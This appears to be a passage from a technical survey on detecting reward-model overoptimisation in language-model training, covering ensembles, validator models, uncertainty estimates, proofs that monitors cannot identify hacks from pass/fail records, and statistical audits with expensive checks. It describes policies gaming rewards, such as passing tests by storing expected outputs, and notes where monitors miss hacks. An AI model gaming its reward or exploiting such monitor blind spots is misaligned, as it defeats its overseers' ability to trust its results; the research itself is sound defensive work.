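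These experiments used disagreement to shape the reward, but did not test whether a developer could stop a run at the right moment by watching the variance alone. Once the reward includes a variance penalty, low variance becomes weaker evidence of safety, because training selects for it.

*Helping or Herding?*, which Eisenstein and colleagues published later the same year, reported narrower benefits. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), it found that ensembles help more when their members, unlike Coste's, already differ before fine-tuning, and that a policy can still exploit some faults that all members share.

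Afrin and Shihab also compared combination rules on grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. On 120 test problems, the plain mean selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and the worst-case and variance-penalised rules did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the noise. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room for differences between the rules, and choosing among 32 answers is far milder optimisation than choosing among 12,500.

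### Offsets that look like disagreement

Raw variance can mislead even without hacks, because preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well but have different constants. In this invented example, two models score three responses to one prompt. The centred scores are each model's scores minus its average for the prompt.

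| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Variance of raw scores | Model 1, centred | Model 2, centred | Variance of centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.25 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2.25 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1.00 |

Both models give response C a score of 3, so the variance of its raw scores is zero. But Model 1 ranks C best and Model 2 ranks it worst. A variance penalty on the raw scores would therefore favour the one response on which the models truly disagree.

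Afrin and Shihab prove that expected raw disagreement is the sum of a term from the offsets and a term from errors that vary between responses. Rescaling each model's scores over a whole dataset does not remove the offsets, because they differ from prompt to prompt. Centring the scores within each prompt removes them, and requires no extra responses in GRPO or RLOO, which already sample several per prompt.

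Centring can hide a hack from monitoring once every response in the group contains it, because subtracting the group average also subtracts the models' disagreement about the hack. A developer can avoid this by instead subtracting each model's score for a fixed reference response, such as one that the starting policy wrote. This still cancels the offset but keeps a drift of the whole group visible.

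### Too few labels or divided reviewers

A reward model's prediction of which of two responses reviewers prefer can be uncertain because the model was trained on too little data or because reviewers disagree. Statisticians call uncertainty from too little data epistemic and uncertainty in the outcome itself aleatoric. Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble can separate them approximately. For a pair of responses, let pᵢ be the probability that model i gives to a reviewer choosing the first, and p̄ the average over the models. The predicted variance of one reviewer's choice then splits into

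p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The average on the right estimates how divided reviewers are, and the variance of the pᵢ measures how much the models differ. If every model predicts 50%, all of the 0.25 variance comes from divided reviewers. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.20 of it comes from disagreement between models. Labels for similar pairs would resolve most of that disagreement. Each pᵢ depends only on the difference between two scores, so offsets cancel here too.

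If three in four reviewers prefer the shorter of two answers, the score difference in a Bradley-Terry model approaches log 3, or about 1.10 points, as labels accumulate, and reward models come to agree on it. A quarter of reviewers will still choose the longer answer. Asking one more reviewer won't settle that disagreement, so someone has to decide whose preference counts.

Such disagreement is common. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between human annotators, and they reversed a quarter of their labels to simulate this. They reversed labels at random across the data, but real disagreement is probably concentrated on contested prompts. Their results are therefore better evidence about resistance to noisy labels than about divided opinion.

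### What correlated errors cost

The variance of the pᵢ understates epistemic uncertainty when all the models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab worked out the cost in August 2026. Take J reward models without offsets, whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. Then

error variance of the ensemble's mean = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J], and

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

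The two quantities add up to σ², so for errors of a given size, a higher correlation makes the mean less reliable and reduces the visible disagreement by the same amount. The table applies the formulas to four models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models | Limit on average overstatement with best-of-256 |
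|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.6 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.33 |

The equivalent number of independent models is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). The last column gives an upper limit on how much, on average, the selected response's mean score exceeds its true score. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the limit is √(2v log n), where v is the error variance of the mean. At a correlation of 0.9, using four models instead of one lowers this limit by only 4%.

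In tests with real evaluators, panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

The estimate of 1.5 is rough because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. That judge's independent noise is part of every model's estimated error, which makes the errors look more correlated than they are. But if the judge shares mistakes with the panel, those mistakes cancel in the subtraction and the errors look less correlated.

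An error that all the models share cannot be detected from their scores alone; it takes information from outside the ensemble. If every model overrated confident answers by one point, they would give the same scores as unbiased models would if confident answers really were one point better. In general, adding any quantity to true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. This fits an earlier result by Gleave and Irving (2022), who found, according to Afrin and Shihab, that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

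### Validator models that training never uses

A developer can keep some reward models as validators, which are trained on preference data like the proxy but whose scores never enter the policy's reward. The developer periodically scores a sample of the policy's outputs with both the proxy and a validator. If the proxy's average score has risen by one standard deviation and the validator's by only a fifth of one, most of the gain is probably specific to the proxy. This requires one extra reward model and one extra pass for each sampled response. Anthropic's experiment with two preference models used the same comparison.

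Errors shared by the proxy and the validator shrink the gap between their scores by a predictable amount. Suppose their errors are jointly normal with equal variances and correlation ρ, and are independent of true quality. If best-of-n selects responses that the proxy overrates by 2 points on average, the validator overrates them by 2ρ on average. The gap is then 2(1 − ρ), which at a correlation of 0.56 is 0.88 points instead of 2. A small gap therefore gives only a rough lower limit on how much the proxy overrates the selected responses.

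A validator built from a different base model can catch some faults and miss others. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the Qwen proxy scored invented details well above honest uncertainty in the Qwen policy's responses, while the Llama proxy scored the two about equally. Used as a validator, the Llama proxy would therefore not have rewarded the inventions. But both proxies gave similar scores whether or not a response agreed with a user's mistake, so neither would have detected sycophancy.

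A validator also becomes less reliable the more it is used for selection. If a developer saves 20 checkpoints and keeps the one that the validator scores highest, that is best-of-20 selection against the validator. Using its scores to reject individual outputs optimises against it even more strongly. A developer can avoid most of this by only recording the validator's scores and reserving a separate model for the final decision.

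### Distance from the preference data

Ensembles and validators need extra reward models, which take up memory and computing time. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They use its last-layer embedding, a list of numbers that the scoring weights turn into a score. The network learned to produce useful embeddings from vast amounts of text, but it learned the scoring weights from the preference data alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a score as unreliable if its embedding points in a direction that the preference data rarely covered.

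They first summarise the embeddings of all chosen and rejected responses in a matrix:

M = λI + Σ e eᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive number that makes M invertible. The uncertainty of a new response with embedding e is

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b depends on the dataset and the desired level of confidence.

U is higher in directions absent from the training data and falls as data is added, as epistemic uncertainty should. For example, if embeddings have only two numbers, λ = 1, and all 99 training responses have the embedding (1, 0), then M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one at (0, 1), a direction absent from the data, has an uncertainty of b. With 399 training responses, the uncertainty at (1, 0) falls to 0.05b, so halving it takes about four times the data.

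The developer can compute the inverse of M before training. Each response then takes about d² multiplications for an embedding of d numbers, or about 17 million if d is 4,096. This is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the reward model.

The theorem behind the formula states that, with high probability, the true reward differs from the predicted one by at most U plus a constant. It assumes an infinitely wide network and a technical condition on how that network learns. The constant is unknown, so U can rank responses by uncertainty but can't give an error bar in points. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a synthetic test with known gold rewards, U tracked the difference between gold and proxy rewards and signalled overoptimisation.

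U can also be low where the training data provide no information about the score. Suppose the two responses in every training pair were equally long. A comparison provides information only about the difference between its two responses, so the effect of length on the score would be a guess. But the embeddings record length, which makes it a well-covered direction in M, so U would stay low when the policy started writing longer responses. U also stays low for hacks that resemble the training data, because it measures unfamiliarity rather than error.

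Few independent studies have tested the method as a warning sign. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) lists it among the uncertainty-based corrections but leaves it out of the main comparisons.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

Distances between embeddings can reflect many features that have nothing to do with preference. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), try to strip these out by passing each response through an information bottleneck. Their reward model first converts the response into a compressed representation, a random vector whose mean and spread the network chooses, and computes the score from that vector alone. Its training maximises

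log σ(score difference) − β × (information cost of both responses).

The information penalty is the KL divergence between a response's vector and a standard normal distribution. Every feature the representation retains adds to the penalty, so the network should keep only features that help predict reviewers' choices.

Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimised responses tended to become outliers in this compressed space. They built an alarm on that observation, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which takes three steps:

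1. Group the current policy's outputs into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance d from each centre to the nearest output of the starting policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in its cluster and add up the results.

If 100 outputs form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the CSI is 20. If 10 of them form a separate cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68. The index grows with the number of outputs, so a developer can only compare values computed from the same number of outputs.

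In a run on helpfulness prompts against an ordinary reward model with no bottleneck, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high. InfoRM was used only to monitor this run. In a run against InfoRM itself, the CSI stayed low. InfoRM also worked better as a reward than Coste's variance-penalised ensemble. On the same prompts, GPT-4 judged the InfoRM policy's answers better in 43% of comparisons and the ensemble policy's better in 24%, and the rest were ties.

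The evidence for the alarm depends on which responses count as overoptimised. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label them from a description of known symptoms, which included conspicuous failures such as excessive caution, straying from the user's request and long stretches of meaningless repetition. The invented details in Wang and colleagues' experiments would be harder to detect with the CSI, which measures distance from the starting policy's outputs. The Qwen policy already invented details most of the time before reinforcement learning, so an answer with invented details after training may lie close to many of those outputs. The CSI could therefore stay low while invented details became more common.

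Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is delayed and requires running the policy on a test set. It also fails with ordinary reward models' representations, in which outliers had little connection to overoptimisation. Developers must therefore train a bottlenecked reward model before using the CSI.

### The policy's hidden states

Hidden states are the intermediate vectors that a language model computes for each token. Huang and colleagues found that, in the policy's deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. Responses with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer rewards.

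R2M feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into the reward model. A small attention layer combines them with the reward model's own embedding, and the hidden states' weight increases during training. R2M adjusts this layer and the scoring layer after every policy update. It trains them on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from each group, marking the highest as preferred, so it needs no new human labels. An extra loss term widens the differences between scores within a group.

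With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5% with little extra compute. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states contributed to the result.

R2M changes the reward but doesn't show the developer when the reward is wrong. It trains the reward model on that model's own ranking, so it can also entrench an error. In the treaty example, R2M would train the reward model to prefer the long, wrong answer D to the off-topic answer A by a wider margin. The policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point and earned higher rewards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to better resistance to exploitation. But overoptimised policies show the same pattern, and the main experiments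 include no gold-reward curve to distinguish the two explanations. Because the reward depends on hidden states, training can also change those states to raise the reward, a risk with any detector that training optimises against.

### What a pass/fail record cannot reveal

All these signals depend on assumptions about how the proxy fails. Moya and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable when a policy is trained on a pass/fail check. Even if a monitor has the complete training record, including every prompt, response and verdict and the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients, it cannot determine from this record alone whether any of the passing responses are hacks (Proposition 4.1).

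The proof compares two possible worlds. Every response that passes the check is correct in world A, but some passing responses are wrong in world B. Everything else is the same, including the check, the prompts, the initial policy and the training procedure.

1. Start both runs with the same random seed. The same policy receives the same prompts and writes the same responses.
2. The check returns the same verdicts, because it tests each response in the same way whether or not the response is truly correct.
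3. The same verdicts lead to the same update, so both runs enter the next step with identical policies. Repeating the argument shows that the two records stay identical to the end.
4. A monitor that sees identical records gives identical answers. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong in world A, and if it stays silent, it is wrong in world B.

Randomising the monitor does not help. Given the same random choices, it still produces the same result in both worlds, so its detection rate in world B equals its false-alarm rate in world A. If it flags 90% of runs with hacks, it also flags 90% of the matching runs without hacks.

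The result rests on these assumptions:

- The check and the prompt distribution stay fixed during training.
- The check accepts every correct response. Dropping this assumption doesn't help the monitor, because it only adds further possible worlds.
- The record contains no other feedback about correctness, such as a human label or the result of a stronger test.
- Nothing that the developer knows about the task rules out either world.

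Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. For Proposition 4.2, Moya and colleagues take a world with both correct responses and hacks, and create a second world by swapping the two groups. Both worlds contain hacks and produce the same record, but each passing response is correct in one and wrong in the other. For any response, a monitor's error rates in the two worlds add to 100%, so it errs at least half the time in at least one of them.

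The same swap limits attempts to correct the policy. Ideally, an update would make hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer. In the swapped world, the same update would make correct responses rarer and leave hacks at least as common as before. By Proposition 4.3, no rule based only on the record can guarantee the desired result in both worlds.

The KL penalty does not depend on correctness, but it can still limit the damage from hacks. The total probability of hacks can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and no longer restricts anything. The policies of Wang and colleagues ended more than 100 nats from their starting points.

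These theorems show that no monitor is guaranteed to work in every possible world. A monitor can still work in the actual world if the developer knows something that rules out the others. Suppose a coding task asks for a function that sorts any list, and a response passes the visible tests by storing their expected outputs. The record alone doesn't rule out a world in which this counts as correct, but the developer knows that it doesn't and can search the passing programs for stored answers.

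These warning signs also bring in outside information, though less reliably. Reward models in an ensemble or a validator contain information from human comparisons that a pass/fail record lacks, and they help if their errors differ from those of the evaluator in use. Embedding uncertainty helps if the proxy fails mainly on text unlike its training data, and the CSI helps if hacks differ from the starting policy's outputs. A developer can test these assumptions only by independently judging some of the responses, including ones that raised no alarm.

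## Measuring the gap with a sample of expensive checks

A random sample of expensive checks can estimate a policy's true quality without assuming how the proxy fails, if the expensive evaluator is sound. The sample has to be small, so the estimate is noisy, and the main difficulty is telling a real decline from noise.

### The audit procedure

A developer can compare checkpoints, the saved copies of the policy from different moments in training, in six steps:

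1. Before training, set aside a fixed collection of prompts that training never uses.
2. Score the starting policy's responses to these prompts with both evaluators, and record each evaluator's mean and standard deviation. To put later scores on a common scale, subtract the recorded mean and divide by the recorded standard deviation.
3. At each checkpoint, sample one response per prompt and compute its proxy reward.
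4. Run the expensive check on a random subset of these responses.
5. Estimate the checkpoint's true quality from all the proxy rewards and the smaller set of checks.
6. Compare the estimate with those of earlier checkpoints, allowing for sampling error.

The constants in step 2 must stay fixed. If the developer recomputed them at each checkpoint, every average would be zero and would hide any decline. Even on a shared scale, one point of proxy reward may not equal one point of quality. A noisy but otherwise sound proxy rises faster than quality under optimisation, so the gap alone can't show whether quality has fallen.

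The subset in step 4 has to be random because checking only the highest-scoring responses would measure the quality of those responses, not of the policy's responses overall. Spreading the checks over many prompts also helps, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. One check on each of 200 prompts therefore gives more information than ten checks on each of 20.

### The prediction-powered estimate

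The simplest estimate of quality is the average score of the checked responses, but it ignores thousands of proxy rewards that the developer already has. Let Y be the expensive check's score for a response and f its proxy reward. Average quality splits into two parts:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f].

The developer can estimate the first part from all N responses with a proxy reward and the second from the n checked ones:

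estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The second term is the correction, which equals the average gap with its sign reversed. It removes the proxy's bias, however large, so the estimate is right on average. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) relates it to the older technique of control variates and extends it to dividing a budget among several evaluators.

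Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many expensive labels the method needs. If the two samples are independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

Var(estimate) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Proxy rewards take little compute, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The spread of the correction and the number of checks then determine the precision.

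Subtracting the full proxy reward is not always best. If the developer gives it a weight λ, the estimate becomes the mean of the checked scores plus λ times the difference between the mean proxy reward of all responses and that of the checked ones. Its variance is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n + λ² Var(f)(1/n + 1/N).

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

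When N is much larger than n, this is the slope of a regression of Y on f, and the variance becomes

Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy reward and the expensive check's score. The proxy therefore reduces the number of checks needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ².

For example, suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A weight of 1 gives the correction a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, which saves 20% of the checks. The best weight, 0.6, lowers the variance to 0.64 and saves 36%. If the correlation were below 0.5, a weight of 1 would be worse than ignoring the proxy.

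The saving tends to shrink as hacks spread. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and a weak test accepts all the correct programs and one in five of the wrong ones. The squared correlation between the weak test and the full test suite is then 0.67, so using the weak test saves two thirds of the full runs. If the policy later learns to get four in five of its wrong programs past the weak test, the squared correlation falls to 0.11 and the weak test saves only a ninth of the full runs, just when the developer most needs a precise estimate. The weight λ therefore needs re-estimating at each checkpoint.

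The estimate remains unbiased with any cheap score, so a developer can use a validator model's score instead of the one that training maximises if it tracks the expensive check better. Even a score negatively correlated with quality can help, because λ can be negative. Chen and colleagues also note that a fitted curve can do better than a straight line. When the highest proxy rewards belong mostly to hacks, quality rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, and a straight line misses most of that relationship.

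### Comparing two checkpoints

In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs 200 expensive checks at each of two checkpoints and gives the proxy a weight of 1. The corrections have a standard deviation of 0.9 at both checkpoints.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 1.10 | 1.40 | +0.30 |
| Mean correction | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| Estimated quality | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

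The apparent drop could be noise rather than overoptimisation. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.9/√200 = 0.064, so the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.08.

The number of checks required depends on the size of the drop and the desired power, which is the probability of detecting a drop that is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each checkpoint needs

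n = 2 × 0.9² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,270 checks.

With 200 checks per checkpoint, the power to detect a drop of 0.1 is only about 20%, and the smallest drop detectable with 80% power is 0.25. Detecting a drop of 0.1 with 80% power would take about 1,270 checks per checkpoint. Halving the drop to 0.05 quadruples that to about 5,080. Running 1,270 checks at both checkpoints would cost about $89 at the search prices in Prasad and colleagues' project, 3.5 cents per response, or $12,700 at an assumed $5 per human review.

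The same 200 checks give clear evidence that the gap has widened. The average gap grew from 0.15 to 0.55, and this increase is more than four times its standard error. About 80 checks per checkpoint would detect a change that large with 80% power. A developer can therefore learn that the proxy's gains are no longer trustworthy long before they can show that quality has fallen.

### Using the same prompts twice

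Checking responses to the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce the number of checks. If r is the correlation between a prompt's corrections at the two checkpoints, the variance of the estimated change is

2 × 0.9² × (1 − r) / n,

so the requirement falls from 1,270 to 1,270 × (1 − r). Some correlation is likely because a reward model that overrates one answer about tax law may overrate the next one too. Pairing also cancels the reward model's arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants make no difference to the average over a fixed set of prompts, but they add noise when different prompts enter the two samples.

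The table gives the number of checks needed at each checkpoint to detect a drop of 0.10 with 80% power. It assumes standard deviations of 1 for both scores and a correlation of about 0.6 between them.

| Design | Checks per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Expensive checks alone, different prompts | 1,570 |
| Proxy with a weight of 1, different prompts | 1,270 |
| Proxy with the best weight, different prompts | 1,005 |
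| Proxy with a weight of 1, same prompts, r = 0.5 | 635 |
| Proxy with a weight of 1, same prompts, r = 0.7 | 380 |

With the best weight and paired prompts, the number of expensive checks the proxy saves depends on how well changes in its scores between the checkpoints correlate with changes in quality on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be high when the proxy's ordinary correlation with quality is moderate, and the reverse can also happen. A developer can estimate the correlation between changes from a pilot sample of a few dozen prompts.

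*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that pairing can in theory be more or less precise than not pairing, depending on how the scores vary together. Pairing was generally better in the paper's tests on six machine translation datasets. Those tests compared different translation systems, and two checkpoints of one policy should usually resemble each other more. However, a hack that appears on only some prompts would weaken the correlation, because the correction would change on those prompts and not on the rest.

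### Why old corrections expire

A correction measured at one checkpoint may not hold at later ones. In the example, adding the old correction of −0.15 to the new proxy mean of 1.40 gives an estimated quality of 1.25, but the estimate from the current checks is 0.85. Using the old correction would show a gain of 0.30 when quality may have declined.

This error follows directly from the formula. The estimator assumes that the checked responses and the responses with only proxy rewards come from the same distribution. After the policy moves, the old checks describe responses that it may no longer write. Combining the new proxy mean with the old correction gives, on average,

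new quality + (new gap − old gap).

The error equals the growth in the gap, which the audit is supposed to measure. Scoring more responses with the proxy doesn't reduce this error. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) attributes the growing gap to the policy's move away from the reward model's training data.

A developer could reweight the old responses by how much more or less likely the new policy is to write each one, but only after a small update. Once the policies differ by several nats, a few old responses carry nearly all the weight, and a newly learned hack may not appear in the old sample.

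Reusing the prompts is safe, because the developer samples and checks new responses to them. But if the developer retrains the reward model on checked responses, those checks no longer give an unbiased correction, because the retrained model will fit them better than the rest and the gap will look too small. The developer can avoid this with fresh checks or with cross-fitting, which uses each part of the data to correct a model trained on the other parts.

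### Testing after every batch of checks

The figure of 1,270 checks assumes a single test, planned in advance. In practice, a developer looks at the results after every batch and reacts to the first bad result. Each look is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per look, twenty independent looks would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in the monitoring of language model products. A common practice is to compare a rolling window of recent scores with a baseline and repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. This procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed on one dataset, and 67% on another.

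One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. With 20 looks, each test gets 0.25%, and the example requires about 2,420 checks per checkpoint instead of 1,270. The developer also has to choose the number of looks beforehand.

An anytime-valid test removes that restriction. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Suppose a developer tolerates hacks in up to 10% of responses. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each check by

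1 + 2(x − 0.1),

where x is 1 if the response is a hack and 0 otherwise. A hack multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and any other response multiplies it by 0.8. If the true hack rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average.

Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The developer can check the wealth after every expensive check, and stop or collect more data at any time, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. The wealth reaches 20 after roughly 20 checks if the true hack rate is 30%, and after about 110 if it is 20%.

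The guarantee requires choosing each bet before seeing the next result, but the bet can change between checks. A fixed bet can work badly when the problem starts late. In this example, 100 checks with a hack rate of 5% would reduce the wealth to about one ten-millionth. If the rate then jumped to 30%, detection would take about 125 checks instead of 20. Li's test sets each bet from earlier observations, so it can bet little or nothing while there is no sign of a change. Another solution is to start a new test at each checkpoint and give each test a share of the 5% false-alarm probability.

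The same method works for any score with known limits, such as the paired change in quality rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It usually takes more checks than a single planned test when the drop is exactly the planned size, but it can stop early if the drop is larger. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) reports substantial savings from early stopping compared with a fixed sample, although it tested simpler decision policies rather than language models.

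### Telling a worse policy from a changed judge

When the expensive check uses a commercial language model as the judge, a falling score may come from the provider changing the judge rather than from a change in the policy. Li's method, published in June 2026, distinguishes the two with anchors, which are old responses with fixed human scores. The current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and a second anytime-valid test tracks the difference between its scores and the human ones. A change in the policy can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move this difference.

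The method compares when the two tests raise an alarm. It identifies the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the quality alarm within a set number of items, called the guard window. Otherwise it identifies the system under evaluation as the cause. The anchor test must detect changes in the judge quickly, because a judge that has become stricter also lowers the system's scores and can set off the quality alarm.

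Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, with a change to the judge after the first 300. The change was either a real switch to a slightly more lenient model version or a new prompt that told the judge to be stricter. In the main setting, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item, and the guard window was 300 items.

| Change in the judge | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
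| More lenient version, correctly detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt, correctly attributed | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because a more lenient judge raises scores and so can't trigger an alarm for declining quality. With only 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 items, and a shorter guard window, the method failed in a simulated shift towards strictness on assistant responses. It attributed the drop in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs, even though only the judge had changed.

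If the judge and the policy change at once, the method reports only the change in the judge, which doesn't rule out a change in the policy. In a training run, the developer would have to rescore the responses from both checkpoints with one version of the judge. If the provider allows it, fixing the judge's version in advance avoids the problem.

Anchors also can't reveal a policy that has learned to fool an unchanged judge. The judge gives the policy's responses undeservedly high scores but still scores the old anchors as before. Detecting this takes human review of the policy's current responses. Li tested only streams of evaluations, not training runs in which a policy was optimising against the judge.

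### What the average leaves out

An average gap can hide a severe failure in a small group of responses. If the proxy overrates 95% of responses by 0.05 points and the top-scoring 5% by 3 points, the average gap is only about 0.20 points. Training reinforces the top-scoring responses most strongly, so their errors matter most for what the model learns next.

A random sample of 200 responses would contain only about ten from the top 5%. If a hack occurs in 1% of responses, 200 checks have a 13% chance of missing it entirely. Finding no hacks in 200 checks therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

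Averages can also hide a decline on one type of prompt, as when Wang and colleagues' policies stopped answering factual questions. When quality fell mildly on one topic in Li's study, a test on the pooled scores never detected the decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of all items. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same number of judgements. Running more tests requires a stricter threshold for each, but here the clearer signal more than made up for this.

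Wolf and colleagues compare the whole distribution of proxy rewards with the distribution of gold rewards. They first rescale both sets of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how similar scores are within each set and between the two sets. For n responses with proxy rewards a₁ to aₙ and gold rewards b₁ to bₙ, the squared MMD is

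average of k(aᵢ, aⱼ) over i ≠ j + average of k(bᵢ, bⱼ) over i ≠ j − 2 × average of k(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all i and j.

The function k measures the similarity of two scores. Wolf and colleagues use the squared exponential, which can be written as

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ sets how far apart two scores can be and still count as similar. If the two distributions match, scores are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

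In an invented example with ℓ = 1, half of the rescaled proxy rewards are −1 and half are +1, while four fifths of the gold rewards are 0.5 and the rest are −2. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so comparing means and variances would not reveal the difference. The average similarity is 0.568 within the proxy rewards, 0.694 within the gold rewards and 0.545 between them. The squared MMD is therefore 0.568 + 0.694 − 2 × 0.545, or about 0.17, because the gold rewards include a group of very low values that the proxy rewards lack.

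Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters and computed the MMD on 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 steps. The MMD fell at first, then rose once the policy had moved far from its starting point. It rose fastest in the first of four training rounds, but it also rose in later rounds, even though retraining the reward model on new comparisons had brought the average proxy and gold rewards closer together.

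The MMD also misses some errors. Rescaling removes any difference in the averages, so a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount has an MMD of zero, even as that amount grows. The MMD also doesn't account for which score belongs to which response, so it is zero even if the proxy ranks responses in exactly the wrong order, as long as the two sets of scores have the same shape. It can therefore supplement the average gap but not replace it. Wolf and colleagues had a gold reward for all 2,000 responses, and an estimate from 200 expensive checks would be much noisier.

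A simpler supplement is to sort the checked responses into bands by proxy reward and report the average gap in each band. A gap that grows towards the top band is a direct sign that the highest rewards are going to the wrong responses.

### Stopping, rolling back or continuing

A developer can stop a run without proof that quality has declined. In the worked example, the proxy reward rose by 0.30, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the quality gain is only 0.08. If a gain of 0.08 isn't worth the cost of the training between the two checkpoints, and nothing suggests that the next stretch will do better, the developer should stop the run or change the training. If a gain of that size would matter, the developer can pause training and run additional checks on both checkpoints.

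Another risk of continuing is that an overoptimised policy can be hard to repair. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model in every round and compared several starting points for the policy. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. The continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The team attributes this to lost variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few distinct responses for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights improved results on average but did not rescue the most overoptimised runs.

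These results favour rolling back to a checkpoint from before the gap widened, though they come from a small policy and a weak KL penalty. Going back to the start discards real progress. A recent checkpoint may keep more of it, so developers need to save checkpoints often enough to have a good one available.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest estimated quality biases that estimate upward. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each had an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.064, the highest estimate would be about 0.12 points too high on average. Fresh checks on the leading candidates remove this bias. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* describes a more formal method that keeps a set of policies that could still be the best and drops the clearly worse ones as data arrive. In a simulated example with six policies and 5,000 observations, the best policy stayed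 in the set throughout and was eventually the only one left.

Stopping every run at the same step is simpler but unreliable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the point at which reward hacking becomes dominant in coding tasks varies substantially between training recipes, and even between repeated runs of the same recipe. The initial hacking rate did not determine this point either.

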